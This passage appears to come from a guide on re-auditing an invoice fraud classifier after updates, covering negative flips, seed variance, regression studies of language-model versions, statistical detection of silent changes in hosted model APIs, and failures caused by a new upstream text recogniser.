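2. Rerun a stored set of invoices on the old version, to check that the test still reproduces the recorded results, and then on the new one.
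3. Count the decisions that changed, and find out which changes were improvements.
4. Test the new version on a fresh random sample of recent invoices.
5. Decide, by criteria written before the update, whether to repeat the rest of the audit.

The third step matters because an average can hide many changes. Suppose the company reruns 2,000 stored invoices after the June retraining.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
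|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,900 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 10 |

The number of errors has fallen from 60 to 50, so accuracy has risen from 97% to 97.5%. But 90 decisions have changed, and 40 of them went from right to wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these negative flips and warns that they can disrupt later processes. If all 40 invoices came from one supplier, that supplier would get worse results despite the higher overall accuracy.

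The table doesn't even show that the new version is better. If each changed decision were equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 would occur about a third of the time.

The company also needs to know how many decisions would change if it retrained without new data. It can retrain the old classifier on the old data with ten different seeds and compare the results. If two of these classifiers typically disagree on 4% of the stored invoices, the 4.5% that changed in June is about what a new seed alone would produce. The company could then train several versions on the new data and, among the equally accurate ones, prefer one with few new errors.

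If both versions are deterministic, one run per invoice is enough for this count. With a language model that draws its words at random, the company would have to run each version several times per invoice and compare how often the two versions give each decision.

Negative flips can be common in language models even without random draws. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. On average, the new versions scored 4 to 20 percentage points higher than the old ones. Yet on a set of 500 short programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

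Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would get worse, using signals such as the new model's confidence. No signal worked best for every task and update. They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The old model got some of those requests wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly, so only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain in accuracy.

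The company should keep the stored invoices out of the training data, like any other test set. It still needs the fresh sample, because an old set may not include a new invoice layout.

How much of the audit to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software version, with identical output on every stored case | Speed and security checks |
| Classifier retrained on newer invoices with the same fields | Fresh sample, fairness checks and the search for altered invoices that get through |
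| New type of model, new input field or new use | The full audit |
| Language model replaced by the vendor's next version | The full audit of that component, and a test of the whole chain |

A proof that no small change to an invoice will fool the classifier applies only to the trees the auditor checked, so the auditor has to run the verification program again after any retraining.

Adjusting a model's scores after training is also an update. Cavus tested methods that rescale scores to match the observed frequency of default. These methods generally reduced disagreement between models, but increased it on the two datasets that had fewer than 1,400 usable cases and already accurate probabilities. Each adjustment on those datasets used only 200 to 264 cases, too few to separate a real pattern from noise.

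### Hosted models that change without notice

The five steps assume that the company knows about the update, but a company that rents a language model may not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may change its software or hardware, or modify the model to block new ways around its safety training, even when customers have chosen a fixed version. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These values vary a little between identical requests, but the paper's method applies simple statistics to them and can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

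Other methods need only the output text. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares large samples of a service's output from different dates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost with B3IT, a method that looks for prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. B3IT costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

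The softmax formula shows why undecided prompts work so well. Suppose "query" and "reject" have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and a small update raises the score of "query" by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "query" rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a customer would need tens of thousands of requests to notice. At 0.01, it rises to $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, and a few dozen requests are enough.

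The invoice company could send such prompts every morning. An alarm would mean only that something had changed, perhaps just the type of GPU. The company would then rerun its stored invoices and count the changed decisions. If it found many, it could send every draft to a clerk until the auditor had tested the new version.

### A new recogniser in front of an old classifier

The classifier's results can change even if nobody modifies the classifier. Suppose the company replaces the text recogniser that supplies the classifier's input with a more accurate one. The classifier's digest is the same, and it returns the same score for every stored text, so a test of the classifier alone doesn't detect the change.

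But the classifier learned from the old recogniser's output, including its mistakes. Forged invoices are often poor copies, and the old recogniser tended to leave the date blank on those. The classifier learned to treat a blank date as a sign of fraud and added 1 to the raw score. The new recogniser reads the dates correctly, so a forgery that used to have a raw score of 0.5 now has −0.5, and its fraud score falls from 0.62 to 0.38. As a result, the company catches fewer forgeries even though the text is more accurate.

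*RAGFlip* (2026) studies a similar replacement in search systems, counting the individual queries that get worse results when a new, separately trained search component replaces an old one. It notes that earlier research found that average rankings can improve even when results for particular queries get worse.

To catch this kind of failure, the company has to store the original scans as well as the text. After replacing the recogniser, it should run the scans through the whole chain and compare the final decisions with the old ones. It should also run the old text through the classifier. If the old text gives the old scores and the scans give different ones, the new recogniser caused the difference. The company may then need to retrain the classifier on the new recogniser's output, which would require a new audit of the classifier.
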